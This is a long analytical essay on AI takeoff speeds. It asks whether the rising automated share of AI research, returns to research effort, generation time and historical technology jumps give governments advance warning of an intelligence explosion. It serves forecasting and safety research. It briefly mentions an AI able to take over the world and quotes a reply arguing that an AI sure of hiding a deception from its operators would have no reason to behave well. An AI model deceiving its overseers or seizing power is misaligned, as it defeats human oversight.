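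The order in which AI learns tasks matters too. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) finds that when work is a sequence of steps, the gains depend on whether the steps AI can do are next to each other. Suppose a project has ten steps of an hour each, AI can do five, and a person needs half an hour to hand over and check each unbroken run of AI steps. If the five are consecutive, the project takes five and a half hours. If they alternate with human steps, it takes seven and a half. *Workflows and Automation*, a Stanford working paper, makes a similar point about what people learn by doing tasks themselves. For example, people who write their own analysis code may judge the results better, so they may keep doing some tasks that AI could do. The first few tasks that AI masters in a cluster linked this way therefore add little or no output, and the rest add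 more.

### Weak links in the historical record

The automated share of the American economy rose between 1950 and 2023, but economic growth did not accelerate. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate that machines did about a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. These estimates are rough because Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the tasks in each sector and label them as automated or not.

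They attribute the combination to what they call weak links. If tasks are complements, the scarcest one limits output, however much there is of everything else. They calculate that if AI did a third of the economy's work, by value, at no cost and without limit, total output would rise by just under a fifth, given an elasticity of substitution of 0.3. That calculation leaves out what the replaced workers do next. According to GATE's documentation, the bottleneck is weaker the faster they move to the remaining tasks. In Tadepalli's formula, everyone moves at once. If nobody moved, a company with an unlimited AI workforce would have half the capacity the formula gives at an automated share of 50%, and a tenth at 90%.

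Jones and Tonetti then project growth forward, with research itself becoming more automated. If all machines improve as fast as computers have, growth is about 6% a year in 2030 and nearly 10% in 2040. If machines can also do every task, income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, which is how the model represents an explosion in growth. There is no explosion if 3% of tasks always need people. In a slower projection, based on private business as a whole, growth looks the same for the next 75 years whether or not automation is eventually complete.

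We can't infer much about AI companies from these dates, because their tasks involve hardly any physical work and their tools change every few months. The same late speed-up may occur there, though, which would make the pace of progress a poor early indicator of full automation. For most of the rise in automation, progress would be about as fast if the automated share were going to stall at 97% as if it were going to reach 100%.

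### The share gives an earlier warning than the pace

The third premise of the argument for advance warning is that the measure shows how near the decisive point is. Amdahl's law gives a reason to watch the automated share. Suppose the share starts at 50% and rises by five points a year, and research goes as fast as the law allows. Progress is then 3.3 times its normal speed after four years, ten times after eight, and twenty times after nine. A regulator who plans to act when progress reaches ten times its normal speed has two years left before full automation, while one who plans to act when the share reaches 70% has six years.

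Both regulators have much more time if the share rises steadily than they do in Davidson's small calculation, where faster research also makes the share climb faster. If the share takes five years to go from 20% to 100% in that calculation, it passes 70% about eight months before full automation, and progress reaches ten times its normal speed only about four weeks before it.

People outside AI companies are more likely to notice the pace of progress, because they see new models and what those models can do. A moderate pace may reassure them. If AI did 80% of the work, Amdahl's law predicts that progress would be only five times faster than normal, shortly before it speeds up sharply. Outsiders could mistake that pace for evidence that automation has limited effects.

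Some dangers don't depend on the pace of AI research. Charles Jones argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may make its risks arrive sooner, because damage to a single link can do great harm. AI that was superhuman only at software engineering could help someone attack the financial system while people still limited the pace of AI research.

The automated share gives an early but imprecise signal. In the table, research capacity at an 80% share could be 5, 10 or 52 times the human level, depending on the elasticity and the size of the AI workforce. The share alone therefore does not show how much more research would speed up once the last tasks were automated. Forecasters can avoid part of this problem by defining milestones by the weakest skill. In the scenario *AI 2027*, a "superhuman coder" has to outperform all research engineers at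 every pure engineering task. As a participant in the discussion *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction* pointed out, such a milestone already includes whichever task would otherwise hold up the rest. Reaching it is better evidence of what remains, but it comes later than a high average share.

### When the late surge disappears

Watching the share gives better warning than watching the pace of progress only if the surge comes late, and it doesn't always. If the AI workforce is only ten times the size of the human staff, almost nine tenths of the gain in capacity has arrived by the time the share reaches 80%, and further increases in the share have little effect. The company would see its biggest gains midway through the share's rise, when the pace would be as good a signal as the share. The late surge would return if AI became cheap enough to run for the company's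 AI workforce to grow from ten times the human staff to a thousand times. Tadepalli's conditions for a software intelligence explosion reflect this, since they require both the share and the efficiency of AI to rise fast enough.

The gains also come earlier when tasks are easier to substitute for one another. At an elasticity of 1, no task is a weak link, and an AI workforce worth 1,000 times the staff gives a capacity of about 63 at a share of 50%, compared with 5.8 at an elasticity of 0.61. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes a model of the whole economy with an elasticity of 1, in which automating about 13% of tasks is enough for explosive growth. The economists behind the model think bottlenecks are important in reality, but that automating new tasks fast enough can offset the drag.

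AI also speeds up people's work on tasks that it can't do alone. AI does 26% of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level supervision, and Amdahl's law would allow a speed-up of at most 1.35 times from that share. METR put the company's pace at about double its earlier one. The comparison is loose because METR's figure is not a speed-up in the strict sense, but people would need to be only about one and a half times as fast at the other 74% of the work to account for a doubling. If this help keeps growing, progress will speed up well before the last tasks are automated, and the pace will give an earlier warning than Amdahl's law implies.

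If experiments are the main constraint, even full automation may produce no surge. In the ten-week project with six weeks of waiting, it would raise progress to at most 1.7 times its normal speed. The rising share would then be a false sign of an approaching explosion.

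## Whether acceleration can sustain itself before automation is complete

An intelligence explosion could also begin while people still do some of the research, if AI progress can already sustain its own acceleration. Anyone who treats full automation as the deadline for preparing would then be planning for too late a date.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI systems can keep speeding up AI progress without growth in human labour, computing power or any other outside input. In their models, full automation does not set off an intelligence explosion if ideas become harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them, contrary to the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 claim that machines able to design better machines would certainly do so. A strong enough feedback loop can also sustain itself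 while people are still part of it, so self-sustaining acceleration can begin before or after full automation.

### The return to research effort

The simplest case to analyse is the one in which AI already does all the research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, examines this case with the stock of chips held fixed. Better software would let the same chips do more research, but each improvement would use up one of the easier ideas, so the next would take more work. If the gain in research outweighed the added difficulty, AI progress would keep accelerating through better software alone, which Eth and Davidson call a software intelligence explosion.

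Whether acceleration can sustain itself depends on the return to research effort, *r*, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Suppose all past research on AI software adds up to 1,000 person-years, and an automated workforce does another 1,000 in a year. That doubles the total effort, so software efficiency doubles *r* times that year.

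- If *r* is 1, software is now twice as efficient, and the same chips do 2,000 years of work in a year. The next doubling of the total needs 2,000, so it again takes a year, and progress continues at a steady exponential rate.
- If *r* is 2, software is four times as efficient, and the next doubling takes six months. Progress accelerates without outside help.
- If *r* is 0.5, software is only 1.4 times as efficient, and the next doubling takes about 17 months. Progress slows down.

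Researchers estimate *r* from past data by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli collects the published figures. Ege Erdil and colleagues found 0.83 for chess programs. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill found 1.26 for computer vision (range 0.73 to 2.09) and 1.89 for language models (range 1.07 to 3.21). Eth and Davidson's range was 1 to 4. Most of these estimates are above 1, but the ranges for chess and computer vision extend well below it.

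Small differences in *r* make large differences in time. The table assumes that AI does all the research, that software efficiency initially doubles every 4.5 months, the current rate estimated by Chan, Winter and colleagues, and that nothing else slows progress.

| Return *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Time until progress is ten times faster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.83 | 115% | never |
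| 1 | 100% | never |
| 1.07 | 96% | 7.6 years |
| 1.26 | 87% | 2.5 years |
| 1.89 | 72% | 1.2 years |

Chan, Winter and colleagues calculated that a tenfold speed-up would take 17 months, which corresponds to an *r* of about 1.65, nearer the higher of Ho and Whitfill's two central estimates. If the lower estimate is right, society would have another year to adapt. The true times would probably be shorter at any given *r*, because partial automation would already have raised the pace above today's by the time AI could do everything.

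### Two conditions while people still do some of the work

In Tadepalli's model, people always do some share of the tasks, however small. The numbers of chips and human researchers stay fixed, and AI progress feeds back into research in two ways. Capability progress lets AI do a larger share of the tasks. Efficiency progress gets more research out of each chip on tasks AI can already do, and better work on those tasks counts as more work.

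A software intelligence explosion needs improvements in both AI efficiency and AI capability. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people hold research back. If only capability improves, research capacity levels off at the sum of the human and AI workforces.

Each of the two has a return that works like *r*, and both must exceed 1. The efficiency return is the number of times AI's output per chip doubles for each doubling of total research effort. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and the staff of leading AI companies about 2.4-fold. These rates give a return of 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

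The capability return measures how much the ceiling that human-only tasks put on research capacity rises as total research effort grows. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.61, halving the share of tasks that only people can do raises the ceiling about sixfold. Tadepalli infers how fast this share is shrinking from the growing length of the tasks that AI can complete, which gives a capability return of 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. At 3.45, each doubling of total research effort raises the ceiling 11-fold, and a twofold rise would be enough to keep the loop going.

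These conditions describe the long run, when the lower of the two returns decides the outcome. Assessing advance warning also requires the combined return at the stages in between, which Tadepalli's equations can give. With his central estimates and an AI workforce equivalent to 1,000 times the human staff, the combined return falls from 3.4 at an automated share of 50% to 2.6 at 90%, 1.9 at 95% and 1.1 at 99%. The loop is strongest while people still do much of the research, because each newly automated task removes a bottleneck. Near full automation, few bottlenecks remain and further progress depends on efficiency.

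If this is right, self-sustaining acceleration doesn't start at a threshold near 100% automation, and it might even end at full automation. With an efficiency return of 0.9 instead of 1.07, the combined return stays above 1 until the automated share reaches about 99%, then drops below 1. Research capacity would by then be several hundred times the human level, so the slowdown would come too late to help anyone who had waited for it.

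Taken literally, the calculation also implies that the loop already sustains itself, provided that AI companies' AI workforces are much larger than their human staffs. The model probably overstates the loop's strength, because in it people change tasks instantly and experiments need no computing power.

Tadepalli ran the model 200,000 times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges. The capability and efficiency returns both exceeded 1 in 49% of the runs. Only the capability return did in 37%, only the efficiency return in 7%, and neither in the remaining 7%. The 49% is the share of runs that explode when the ranges are chosen to cover the published evidence, not, as Tadepalli points out, the probability of an explosion. Other reasonable ranges would give other shares.

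The outcome depends heavily on how efficiency growth is estimated. Tadepalli averaged four studies and gave half the weight to one based on the prices of openly available models. That study alone would put the efficiency return at about 1.36, while the most pessimistic of the four would put it at about 0.1. None of the runs in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth exploded, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth. Learning the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning all the other inputs together. For advance warning, it is therefore important to track how quickly AI gets cheaper to run at a fixed quality, as well as the automated share.

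### A threshold in research productivity

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the loop more directly, from how much researchers benefit when models improve. They multiply three quantities: how much software efficiency a company gains from more research effort, how much models improve when software is more efficient, and how much effective research effort rises when models improve. The acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than 1.

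They put the first quantity at about 1, because software efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. For the second, they estimate that doubling effective compute has added about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Nobody has measured the third quantity well, so they calculate how large it would have to be for acceleration to sustain itself, and find that each extra point must raise research productivity by at least 15%. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

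The recent gain seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI in engineering work. In 2026, Anthropic engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, which is below 15% even though Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high.

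The gap between the estimated gain and the threshold is less secure than it looks. The 9% gain is an average over more than a year, and the gain per point has probably been rising. The threshold is based on an estimate that software efficiency triples each year in the main phase of training. They also list an estimate of tenfold a year for the whole of AI development, which would lower the threshold to about 7%. With the 4.5-month doubling time of Chan, Winter and colleagues, the threshold would be about 9%, the same as the estimated gain.

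Faster growth in research effort would push the threshold back up, and there is some evidence of such growth. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to its own coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Two of the researchers behind the paper, in a note for METR, describe its calibration as very loose and a first draft. The calibration is reasonable evidence that the loop was not far above the threshold in mid-2026, but weak evidence that it was safely below.

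A company might also cross the threshold without noticing. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a closely related condition by comparing how much each gain in AI's research ability speeds up later research with how quickly research gets harder. Just above the threshold, gains compound so slowly that the result looks like ordinary acceleration. Progress can also be fast well below the threshold if a company is spending heavily on chips and staff. Burtsev concludes that a steep benchmark curve can't show whether a company has crossed the threshold, and that a better sign is whether each gain in research ability is becoming more effective at producing the next.

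Measuring AI companies separately may not show whether acceleration can sustain itself, because the companies learn from one another. Suppose that each gain at either of two companies leads to 0.7 further gains at the same company and 0.4 at the other. Neither company could sustain acceleration on its own, but across both companies each gain leads to 1.1 more, so progress accelerates.

Feedback can also run through money. Davidson and the economists Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek, whose 13% threshold for explosive growth appeared in World Commerce Review, study feedback across several parts of the economy at once. In a version that Cunningham and colleagues adapt from their work, better AI brings in more money, which buys more chips and data, which improve AI further. The strengths of the loops add up, so if the software loop had a strength of 0.6 and the loops through money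 added 0.5, the total would pass 1 even though software alone did not. The 15% threshold could therefore be too high. The loops through money would run more slowly because chips take time to build, so an acceleration that depended on them would leave more time to respond.

A self-sustaining acceleration can still run out. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with some parts of model training than with others. If two necessary processes each use half the computing power and AI cuts one's use to almost nothing, training becomes about twice as efficient, and improving that process further adds little. Some techniques are also close to their limits. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's computing power can at most double its output. In one of Burtsev's simulations, which use invented parameters, the loop passes the threshold only slightly and falls back below it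 well before AI reaches broad human competence. AI still reaches that level after 13 years, compared with 24 without the loop.

Such growth spurts complicate a warning, because a short spurt would at first look the same as a lasting explosion. A government that responded to the first spurt might seem to have raised a false alarm, and might then find it harder to act on the next.

### Computing power for experiments and limits on working in parallel

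An explosion driven by software could also fail for lack of computing power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and other work outside its final training runs. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu estimate in two ways how easily researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, and the results conflict. When they count all research computing power, the elasticity of substitution is 2.58, which means researchers can replace chips fairly easily. With only experiments at the scale of the largest models, it is about zero, in which case millions of AI researchers sharing today's chips would add almost nothing to progress.

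Forethought replies that software progress also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If algorithms need half as much, the same chips can run twice as many experiments, so the bottleneck eases as progress continues. This argument works if small experiments can now show what once required large ones.

Evidence on past software progress counts against the reply. Tadepalli reports a study in which Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older AI designs with and without particular innovations. Between 2012 and 2023, the innovations made training about 6,900 times more efficient. Changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training accounted for a factor of about 2,700, and changes that help at any scale accounted for a factor of only 2.6. If future improvements are similar, AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would soon run out of improvements they could use, and further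 gains from better algorithms would require larger training runs. The most pessimistic of Tadepalli's four efficiency figures also comes from this study.

If experiments are the bottleneck, progress will depend on the supply of chips. The world's AI computing capacity doubles about every seven months, but factories and power stations, which outsiders can observe, limit its growth. Governments would then have more time, and an indicator that is easier to track than the automated share of research. But the two elasticities are too far apart for anyone to plan on experiments being the bottleneck.

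Acceleration might also fail to sustain itself because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The estimates of *r* already include some of this duplication, because they come from years in which the staffs of AI companies more than doubled annually. But those companies grew from hundreds of people to thousands. Automation could add the equivalent of millions within months, and it is hard to tell from past growth how much of their work would be new. Forethought argues that more capable systems would do better or faster research, so they would not have to contribute through numbers alone.

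In Tadepalli's model, heavier duplication lowers both returns by the same proportion. Halving them would leave the capability return at 1.7 and the efficiency return at about 0.5. The efficiency return is so close to 1 that reducing it by about 6% would rule out an explosion in the central case. People would then have longer to adapt after full automation, but the combined return could still exceed 1 for part of the transition to full automation.

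### How long each trip round the loop takes

The usual equations treat improvement as continuous, as if each gain in AI's ability helped research at once. But a company has to find an improvement, test it and build it into a system that does research before that system can help find the next one. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this delay the generation time.

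Ord illustrates the importance of generation time, the time one trip around the feedback loop takes, with a scenario that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. AI takes over the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI now runs twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, until speed becomes infinite at the end of four years. That can't literally happen, and Ord shows that the mathematical result depends on the generation time shrinking towards zero. If the generation time has a minimum above zero, only a limited number of trips fit before any given date, and a limited number of finite improvements can't produce infinite speed.

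Ord thinks the generation time likely has a minimum. He suggests AI's help would first shorten the generation time, making growth faster than exponential. Once the time could shrink no further, growth would become exponential, at a steady but very fast rate, and later level off as AI approached some limit.

A minimum time for each trip round the loop would affect the table above. If progress ran ten times faster than today, software efficiency would double about every two weeks. A main training run can take three months, so if every trip needed one, each new model would have to come with a hundredfold gain in efficiency. Burtsev finds a similar limit. If each gain leads to 1.5 further gains and a trip takes six months, the benefit of an initial improvement doubles about every ten months at best, however many researchers or chips the company adds.

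Some improvements, however, don't need a new model. A company can give an existing model better tools or a better program for organising its work, sometimes in seconds. Ord expects these quick improvements to run out if the underlying model stays the same. Forethought expects training runs to become shorter as algorithms improve. The relevant generation time probably depends on a mix of quick improvements and slower ones that need a new model, and a company would have to measure it.

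Ord proposes that governments could require the leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training phase and for the later phase in which models practise on problems with checkable answers. A falling generation time would be a useful warning sign because it indicates how much faster the loop can still become. Companies can also measure it in days, without agreeing on a definition of intelligence.

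Even so, measurements can't show in advance whether an explosion will happen. An explosion depends on returns over the whole course of progress, and strong returns later can make up for weak returns now, but companies can measure only past returns. Ord would treat a return above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and a return below 1 as some evidence against, and would also look at how the return is changing. He adds that even a constant tenfold speed-up, without an explosion, would be dangerous because it would fit a decade of progress into each year. A warning system that looked only for signs of an explosion would miss this speed-up.

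### The case that the loop is too weak

In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam expects very rapid AI progress but no sudden explosion. He mainly argues that the feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, even if AI did the research autonomously. He also argues that progress keeps getting harder, that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, and that better AI may be necessary just to prevent a slowdown. He saw no sign of runaway acceleration in September 2026.

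Naam draws on the model of Cunningham and colleagues, but his gap is much larger than theirs, which is less than twofold (9% against 15%). Most of the difference could come from different estimates of how much AI helps. If the loop is five to ten times too weak, then by Cunningham and colleagues' method the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8 made research only about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain. In a METR survey from early 2026, technical workers estimated their gains at 1.4 to 2 times, and at the lower end of that range Naam's figure is about right. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and the gain for research as a whole is smaller than the gain for individual engineers.

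Evidence published since Naam's essay weakens one of his arguments. In November, METR attributed most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI, which shows that AI's contribution is now large enough to measure from outside the company. By Burtsev's reasoning, this doesn't show that the loop sustains itself, because progress can speed up well below the threshold.

If Naam is right about the size of the gap, the amount of warning depends on how quickly the loop is getting stronger. A loop that doubled in strength every year would close a fivefold gap in a little over two years and a tenfold gap in a little over three. One that doubled every six months would take half as long. No company has published the measurements over time that would show which rate is closer to the truth. Naam says that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, that he could be the next to do so, and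 that the field needs better data.

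## Arguments that the missing abilities arrive abruptly

The equations in Davidson's model and in GATE don't allow the share of tasks that are automated to jump, so neither model can show whether it will. The arguments for a jump are instead about what kind of AI could do the remaining tasks, when people would trust it to work alone, and how other technologies arrived.

### A new kind of AI

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, expects the decisive system to be a different kind of program from today's language models. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that this kind of program will go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent in zero to two years. By superintelligent he means much better and faster than people at working things out in essentially every field. His argument has four premises.

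1. A fairly simple, general learning method exists, because the human brain uses one. The brain's design has to fit in a small genome, and evolution changed little between chimpanzees and people. The same design still managed to invent farming, computers and rockets.
2. Language models lack this method, and more computing power or training won't give it to them.
3. The method needs little computing power. Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card could train a system to human level, with a thousandth of the computation that went into language models in 2022.
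4. Little research separates the first impressive result from superintelligence, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years. Thirty person-years is less than four months' work for a team of a hundred.

The fourth premise implies that the leap would be abrupt. Language models become useful early because they learn by imitating human writing, but Byrnes thinks this naturally limits them to what people already know. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch. Whatever kept it below human level would also keep it from doing anything impressive, so by the time it impressed anyone, the hardest work would already be done. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned board games by playing against itself. Getting such a program to skilled human level takes a lot of work, and getting it far beyond that takes little more.

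If Byrnes is right, the share of AI research already automated doesn't indicate when full automation will arrive. Language models might be doing 30% of AI research tasks or 90% when the new method starts to work. The developers might not use the new system in their own research before it becomes superintelligent. Tens of thousands of groups could train such a system, so tracking every large data centre would give a government little warning.

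Byrnes does not defend the second premise in the essay, and events since June 2025 have gone against part of it. He expected language models to remain productivity tools, like search engines, and never to become autonomous researchers. Anthropic's agents have since designed every experiment in a research project. Byrnes also used the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematics problem with a $1 million prize, to show that money and talent don't guarantee a discovery. A proof found with AI settled it in November 2026. If today's AI can find what people have missed for so long, it may also find the new method. Growth in the automated share would then bring the discovery closer, although nobody could use it to predict the date. Byrnes thinks it makes little difference who finds the method, because AI's abilities would rise just as steeply afterwards.

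A commenter on the post rejects the fourth premise, arguing that developers would have a weak version of the new method before a good one and could combine it with language models. They would probably get their first useful results on a huge cluster of chips. The commenter therefore expects someone to automate large parts of AI research on such a cluster more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. The commenter adds that building language models took many years, even though a 30-page guide could explain much of how they work. From AlphaZero's results, the commenter estimates that going from skilled human play to strongly superhuman play takes 30 to 300 times as much computing power.

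A factor of 30 to 300 could take days or years, depending on how much hardware the first working version uses. If it needs only a few chips, a company with a large data centre can supply the full increase at once. If it already fills the data centre, the company has to wait for more chips and better algorithms. At Davidson's rate of 1.2 orders of magnitude a year, the increase would then take one to two years.

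The size of the leap also depends on how unfamiliar the new method is. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* traces today's chatbots from neural networks in the 1950s through modern deep learning around 2010, the transformer design behind language models in 2017, and step-by-step reasoning in 2024. A system that could do everything would very likely use neural networks and probably deep learning. If the missing idea is as close to current models as step-by-step reasoning was to earlier ones, companies could add it to the models they have, and the share of AI research already automated would still measure progress towards full automation.

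A brain-like method that spent several years as a moderately useful tool would count heavily against Byrnes's view. So would language models that founded and ran billion-dollar businesses without human help, which he thinks they will never do. Evidence in his favour is much harder to find beforehand, because he expects the new method to look like a minor research hobby until shortly before it succeeds.

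### A method that works only above a certain scale

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), put AI self-improvement at the centre of his case, whereas Byrnes's leap doesn't require it. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) introduces the idea with the example of the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942.

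The behavior of such a pile depends on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. Adding uranium raised *k*. While *k* was below 1, the neutron level rose after each change and then settled. When Fermi had a control rod pulled out another twelve inches, *k* reached 1.0006 and the level kept climbing. It doubled every two minutes until the team stopped the reaction 28 minutes later, when it had grown about 16,000-fold. The doubling was that slow only because a small fraction of the neutrons emerge after a delay, without which the same *k* would have doubled the level every tenth of a second.

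In AI, *k* corresponds to the strength of the feedback loop. Yudkowsky gave two reasons to expect a value well above 1. The steps from early hominids to modern humans did not each require exponentially more natural selection, which suggests that gains in intelligence don't get much harder to find. And people built agriculture, science and computing without being able to enlarge or speed up their own brains, whereas AI could reinvest each gain in a bigger and faster mind. The evidence from evolution is thin, and Yudkowsky called his summary of it incredibly oversimplified. He also described possibilities in which the returns fizzle out or produce only steady growth, and left the size of the returns as an open problem.

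The reactor shows that an abrupt event can give excellent warning to someone who understands it. Below the threshold, one neutron leads to a total of 1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1/(1 − *k*) neutrons, which is 10 when *k* is 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. A plot of the neutron level would stay low for a long time and then shoot up, but a plot of 1 divided by the level would fall steadily to zero, and an observer could work out when it would get there. Fermi had calculated that the reaction would start between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks.

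Nobody has a theory of intelligence that allows such a calculation. Yudkowsky compares AI developers' position to adding bricks out of curiosity.

Gundlach and colleagues found that the benefit of some AI methods depends on scale. The benefits built up as training runs grew, which fits a gradual rise better than a threshold. But a company that made each training run ten times larger than the last would get only one measurement per step, and a method could go from useless to decisive between two measurements. Fermi's team moved the reactor's control rod a few inches at a time and waited for the neutron level to settle. An AI company could do something similar by training models of intermediate sizes, at considerable cost.

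### The case that a worse version comes first

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made the opposing case in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He argued that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, because a worse version is easier to build. The slightly worse AI would change the world almost as much, so the most powerful systems would arrive in a world that earlier ones had already transformed.

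Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles within some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At the 3% annual growth he took as normal, doubling takes about 23 years, while doubling in four years requires about 19% a year. If the economy went straight from 3% growth to doubling every year, the takeoff would be fast. Christiano has put the chance of a fast takeoff, by this definition, at about 30%.

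Suppose a company can raise a certain sum from investors to train an AI that could take over the world. Christiano argues that six months earlier, it would have been worth raising half as much to train one that could only transform the world, because the owner would collect enormous profits in the meantime.

He thought the best argument for a jump was the difference between chimpanzees and people, since a small change in the brain produced an animal that could build nuclear plants. Christiano's answer is that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to do science, so that ability could leap as a side effect. AI developers work on usefulness directly, so it should rise more steadily. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* criticises this answer. In a discussion of it, one participant says the disagreement depends on whether simple changes would make chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture.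 If they would, AI developers might come across a similarly simple change to neural networks. If only complicated changes would work, developers probably wouldn't find them by accident.

Christiano gives similar answers to other arguments for a jump. He argues that decisive secret ingredients are rare in the history of technology, and that AI has depended on them less than most fields. If the ability to learn anything is valuable, designers will accept slower, more expensive systems to get a weak version of it early. AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it.

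In a section-by-section reply to the essay, Yudkowsky accepts that every system has a predecessor but denies that the predecessor has a proportionate effect (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). For example, no cryptocurrency with most of Bitcoin's ideas handled a tenth as many transactions a year earlier. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, was accurate enough to start replacing other methods, but the first AlphaFold was not. Incentives can also have thresholds. An AI would have reason to behave well if it expected its operators to see through a small part of a deception, but not if it was certain of hiding everything.

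Yudkowsky's most important objection for advance warning is that AI that is mediocre at self-improvement could come five years before AI that is great at it, or five days before. Christiano's argument gives the order of these events, but an actor who needs time to respond also has to know the interval between them. The four-year test does specify an interval, but it measures world output rather than AI's abilities. World output could fail the test even if AI itself improved smoothly. Yudkowsky expected regulation and bureaucracy to keep economic growth near its usual rate until the very end, and Davidson noted that companies might reserve their best systems for research.

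Past economic growth provides little evidence on this question. Kokotajlo, of the research project AI Impacts, looked for earlier periods that would have failed a comparable test, using longer intervals to suit slower economies. One candidate was the three centuries after 1300, when world output doubled after failing to double in the preceding 1,200 years. But output had doubled during an earlier 1,200-year span, so the case didn't technically count. Output had also fallen between 1100 and 1300, so part of the later growth was a recovery.

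For AI research, a better version of Christiano's test would use the pace of progress at the leading companies. On his view, progress should run at perhaps twice its normal speed for a good while before it runs at ten times. METR's estimate of a doubling at Anthropic is some evidence that this intermediate stage exists. A jump from two to ten times within a few months would count against Christiano, but by then the evidence would be of little use to anyone who had relied on his view.

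### How often past technologies jumped

Christiano's first step is partly a claim about history. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) covers 38 trends, such as the height of the tallest building and the speed of a message across the Atlantic. The researchers measured each jump by the number of years it would have taken at the earlier rate. A sudden rise of 200 units in a record that had been rising by 2 units a year counts as 100 years of progress.

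A study of 38 trends found ten events that clearly broke with the past trend and produced a jump equal to more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. These included the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the George Washington Bridge and nuclear weapons. Twelve of the trends (32%) contained at least one such jump, and about half contained a jump of ten years or more.

These percentages are higher than they would be for technologies in general because the researchers began with inventions that seemed abrupt, which they found through their own knowledge, online searches and outside suggestions. Discover reported that the researchers offered $50 to $500 for strong examples. AI Impacts treats its results as a loose upper bound.

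*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives two other figures. The average trend had a 0.1% chance per year of a large, clear jump, or about 1% per decade, but such jumps supplied 14% of all its progress. The yearly figure is useful for estimating whether an ordinary technology will jump in the next decade. The 14% is more relevant to AI research if most of the remaining distance to full automation will be covered in a few years. Davidson's 6% chance of a jump lies between the two, although he also counted smaller jumps.

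How often a trend jumps depends heavily on what it measures. Trends in a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, had 4.6 jumps each on average, compared with 0.7 for all the others. The six trends that measured how well a product did its main job had only two jumps in total, neither more than a century ahead of the trend. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in explosive power per unit of weight, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar. Neither of the two AI trends, in chess and image recognition, had a jump of ten years or more.

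The ability to do AI research is closer to a measure of overall performance than to a single feature, so this record mildly supports Christiano's view, though six trends are too few to be strong evidence. A jump would also itself be a warning. Growth rates changed sharply in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of these at least one change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a sudden rise in the automated share should lead people to expect faster progress afterwards, not a return to the old rate.

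### When AI no longer needs checking

Some of the jumps came from steady progress that crossed a threshold. The range of aeroplanes grew visibly for years before one could fly the 1,600 miles or so across the Atlantic. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown did it in 1919, they averaged about four times the speed of the fastest passenger ship, so the record for crossing the ocean jumped. Intercontinental missiles were even more predictable. A missile coasts for most of its flight, so one that can cross the Atlantic at all must travel at about 7,000 knots. Grace notes that someone watching the trend in rocket speeds could have forecast the jump.

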